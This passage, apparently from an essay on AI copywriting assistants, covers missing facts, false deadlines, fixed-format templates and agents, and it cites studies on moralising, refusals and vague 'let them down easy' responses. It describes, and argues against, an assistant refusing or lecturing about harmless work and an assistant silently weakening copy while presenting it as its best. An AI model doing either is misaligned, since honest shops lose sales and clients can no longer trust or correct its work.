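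| Policy | Questions asked | Clients lost | Slots published unfilled | False banners | Honest banners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 19 | 931 |
| Ask only if the date is missing | 400 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 961 |
| Write with a slot | 0 | 0 | 20 | 38 | 942 |

Guessing is by far the worst policy. Compared with leaving a slot, always asking prevents 19 false banners, but it adds 1,000 questions and loses 50 clients, and 600 of those questions are about a date the client has already given. An unfilled slot embarrasses the shop but doesn't deceive anyone.

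The 19 extra false banners result entirely from assuming that people are more willing to invent a date when they see a blank. The assistant could make an honest answer easier by adding, "If you haven't set a date, use 'The spring sale is on now.'" If only one in five people without a date then invented one, the slot policy would produce 19 false banners and 961 honest ones, the same totals as asking only when the date is missing, but without the 400 questions.

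Asking questions may also have a drawback that the table leaves out. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whom a language model asked clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. Errors about things the model had asked about were also more likely to go uncorrected than other errors. A shopkeeper who has just told the assistant that the sale ends on the 14th may therefore fail to notice that the banner says the 15th. If the assistant leaves a slot instead, the shopkeeper types the date into the copy directly.

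Leaving blanks for missing facts works less well when those facts affect the whole draft. A cancellation page, for instance, depends on several of the shop's policies, and a draft with eight blanks and three alternative paragraphs would be harder to use than a short message asking what those policies are.

### Chats, templates and agents

In a chat, the assistant can use all five responses because the client reads the draft before anyone else does and can answer a question, fill in a blank or object to a change.

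Many firms instead connect a model to software that requires output in a fixed format. The system prompt might specify a headline of up to 40 characters, a stock line and two button labels, and the software might publish whatever the model returns. A question such as "When does the sale end?" would then appear on the website as the headline, and "[Number] pairs left" would appear with its brackets unless the software fills in the number.

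OpenAI (2024) once drew this distinction with a setting called "interactive". When it was on, the model would by default use a chatty style and ask clarifying questions; when it was off, the model was to include only the requested content. OpenAI notes in its 2025 rules that a model used this way can't determine whether a separate user exists or what that user will see.

When the template is fixed, the assistant needs to write copy that is safe to publish unedited. It can leave the stock line empty if the format allows, or fill it with something that doesn't require a stock count, such as a description of the boot from the product data. It can label any refusal button "No thanks". If the software has a field for notes or errors, the assistant should use it to report the missing count. Firms that build such systems should include this field.

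The system prompt can also supply the facts. If it says that every sale closes on Sunday at midnight, the assistant can rely on that as it would in a chat. It can't rely in the same way on an instruction to write "Fewer than 5 left" on every product, because that claim can hardly be true of the whole catalogue. If the format requires the stock line, the assistant should return an error. The shop would lose one banner, and the error would give someone a reason to check the instruction.

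An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks itself, might write a banner and publish it without anyone reading it first, in which case slots and notes in the draft are useless. But an agent may be able to look up the stock count that a chat assistant has to ask for. It can make the claim if the records support it, and should leave the claim out if it can't find any records.

The agent should take more care over copy that the shop can't withdraw. The shop can take down a mistaken banner in a minute, but it can't recall an email from 50,000 inboxes. OpenAI tells its agents to limit side effects, particularly irreversible ones, and to prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Non-users would include the people who open the email.

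Asking the owner to approve every line would defeat the purpose of the agent. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions can train people to approve everything automatically. The shop would do better to give the agent its sale calendar and access to its stock system at the start. The agent can then ask only about unusual requests, such as an instruction to extend a sale that it has already advertised as ending. It also has to remove its own copy on time, because "Ends tonight" is no longer true after midnight.

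### What caution costs

An assistant that follows the three questions can still be tiresome if it explains its ethics each time. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) call unrequested moralising by AI writing tools a dark pattern, though they mean the assistant's behaviour towards its own user. They ran 24 creative-writing sessions with one Gemini model. In each, they told the model they wanted the hero to realise that lying was the only way to save the day, then judged whether it added a moral lesson.

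The model moralised in a quarter of the sessions. It did so in five of the 12 sessions on harmless subjects, such as making breakfast (42%), and in one of the 12 on sensitive subjects, such as a serial killer (8%). The three raters agreed only moderately on what counted as moralising (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.446), and the study is too small to give a reliable rate. Still, it suggests that developers can't assume a model will lecture users only about dangerous topics.

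Refusals often contain a moral judgment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 23% gave no reason. Moral disapproval may suit a request for help with a violent crime, but it is a poor response to a shopkeeper who has copied a countdown from a competitor. For sales copy, a practical explanation is usually enough, such as "I've left the number blank because it needs to match your stock."

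The same study found that 55% of refusals offered help with something else, while 39% supplied a substitute. A shopkeeper needs the substitute, because if the assistant only writes "I'd be happy to suggest an honest alternative", the shopkeeper has to send another message to get a line the assistant could have written already.

OpenAI illustrates the right tone with a request for a tobacco company's business plan. The model should write the plan and mention the industry's heavy regulation, without opening with ethical questions about selling tobacco. Likewise, an assistant asked to write a trial offer can include the renewal price in the copy without adding commentary on subscription businesses.

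*Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 creative writers for their reactions to an AI that declined ordinary, harmless writing tasks, sometimes with criticism, to make people reflect on their reliance on it. This friction may benefit a novelist, because the writing is supposed to be the novelist's own, but it doesn't help a shoe shop that just needs a banner.

Honest copy can also reduce a client's sales. StubHub earned more when it hid its fee until checkout, so an assistant that writes "€45" instead of "€39" may well lose a shop some orders. That loss doesn't justify advertising the lower price, because the extra sales depend on people not knowing what they will pay. Losing sales through excessive caution, however, is not justified. If the assistant deletes a true deadline because it resembles a false one, the shop sells fewer boots and readers who wanted the discount miss it.

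The procedure also allows some harm. A client can type an invented closing date into the slot and publish it, and the assistant will have helped mislead readers. For a sale banner, accepting that risk seems better than demanding proof from honest shops. Copy that could harm readers far more, such as personal letters about insurance, deserves a stricter check.

### Silently weakening the copy

If a client asked for a guilt-trip button or a banner with a false deadline, an assistant could avoid arguing or lecturing by writing deliberately flat copy and presenting it as its best attempt. The client would have nothing to object to, and readers would be spared the trick.

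The best evidence for this approach is *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 480 people in the United States judged chatbot responses to requests with harmless or harmful motives. Some responses refused outright, some explained the refusal, and some declined but offered related information. Others looked cooperative but were deliberately vague or incomplete, and never mentioned a refusal. These vague responses lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with an explanation or an alternative fell in between.

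The participants liked an honest refusal less than a vague answer, but they rated each response immediately and never had to use it. A shopkeeper would publish the flat banner, see few orders, and perhaps conclude that the sale was a bad idea. The participants also preferred full compliance whatever the motive behind the request, so their ratings don't show how an assistant should treat people outside the conversation.

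The main objection to weakening copy without telling the client is that the client can't correct a mistake. Suppose the assistant wrongly suspects that a deadline is false. If it says, "I've left out 'Ends tonight' because your brief mentions a sale in June," the client can reply that June is when the next sale starts. If it writes a dull banner without explaining why, the client never learns of the misunderstanding, and an honest shop loses sales on the last day of its offer.

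An assistant that deliberately weakens copy without saying so also deceives the client. The claims in a banner are the client's, but the assistant speaks for itself when it hands over the draft and implies that this is the best it can do. Clients who knew that an assistant sometimes did this would have reason to doubt all its work, including copy for honest sales.

thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, rather than "deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should be open about not helping. thezvi thinks this is a good rule for people too. Similarly, when OpenAI's models leave out material because of local legal requirements, OpenAI requires them to tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

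The assistant needs to explain its wording only when it departs from what the client asked for. If the shoe shop asks for a newsletter pop-up and doesn't specify the buttons, the assistant can write "No thanks" without comment. If the shop asked for "I'd rather pay full price" on the second button, the assistant can explain the change in one sentence, such as "I've used 'No thanks' for the second button because I don't write refusals that shame the reader."
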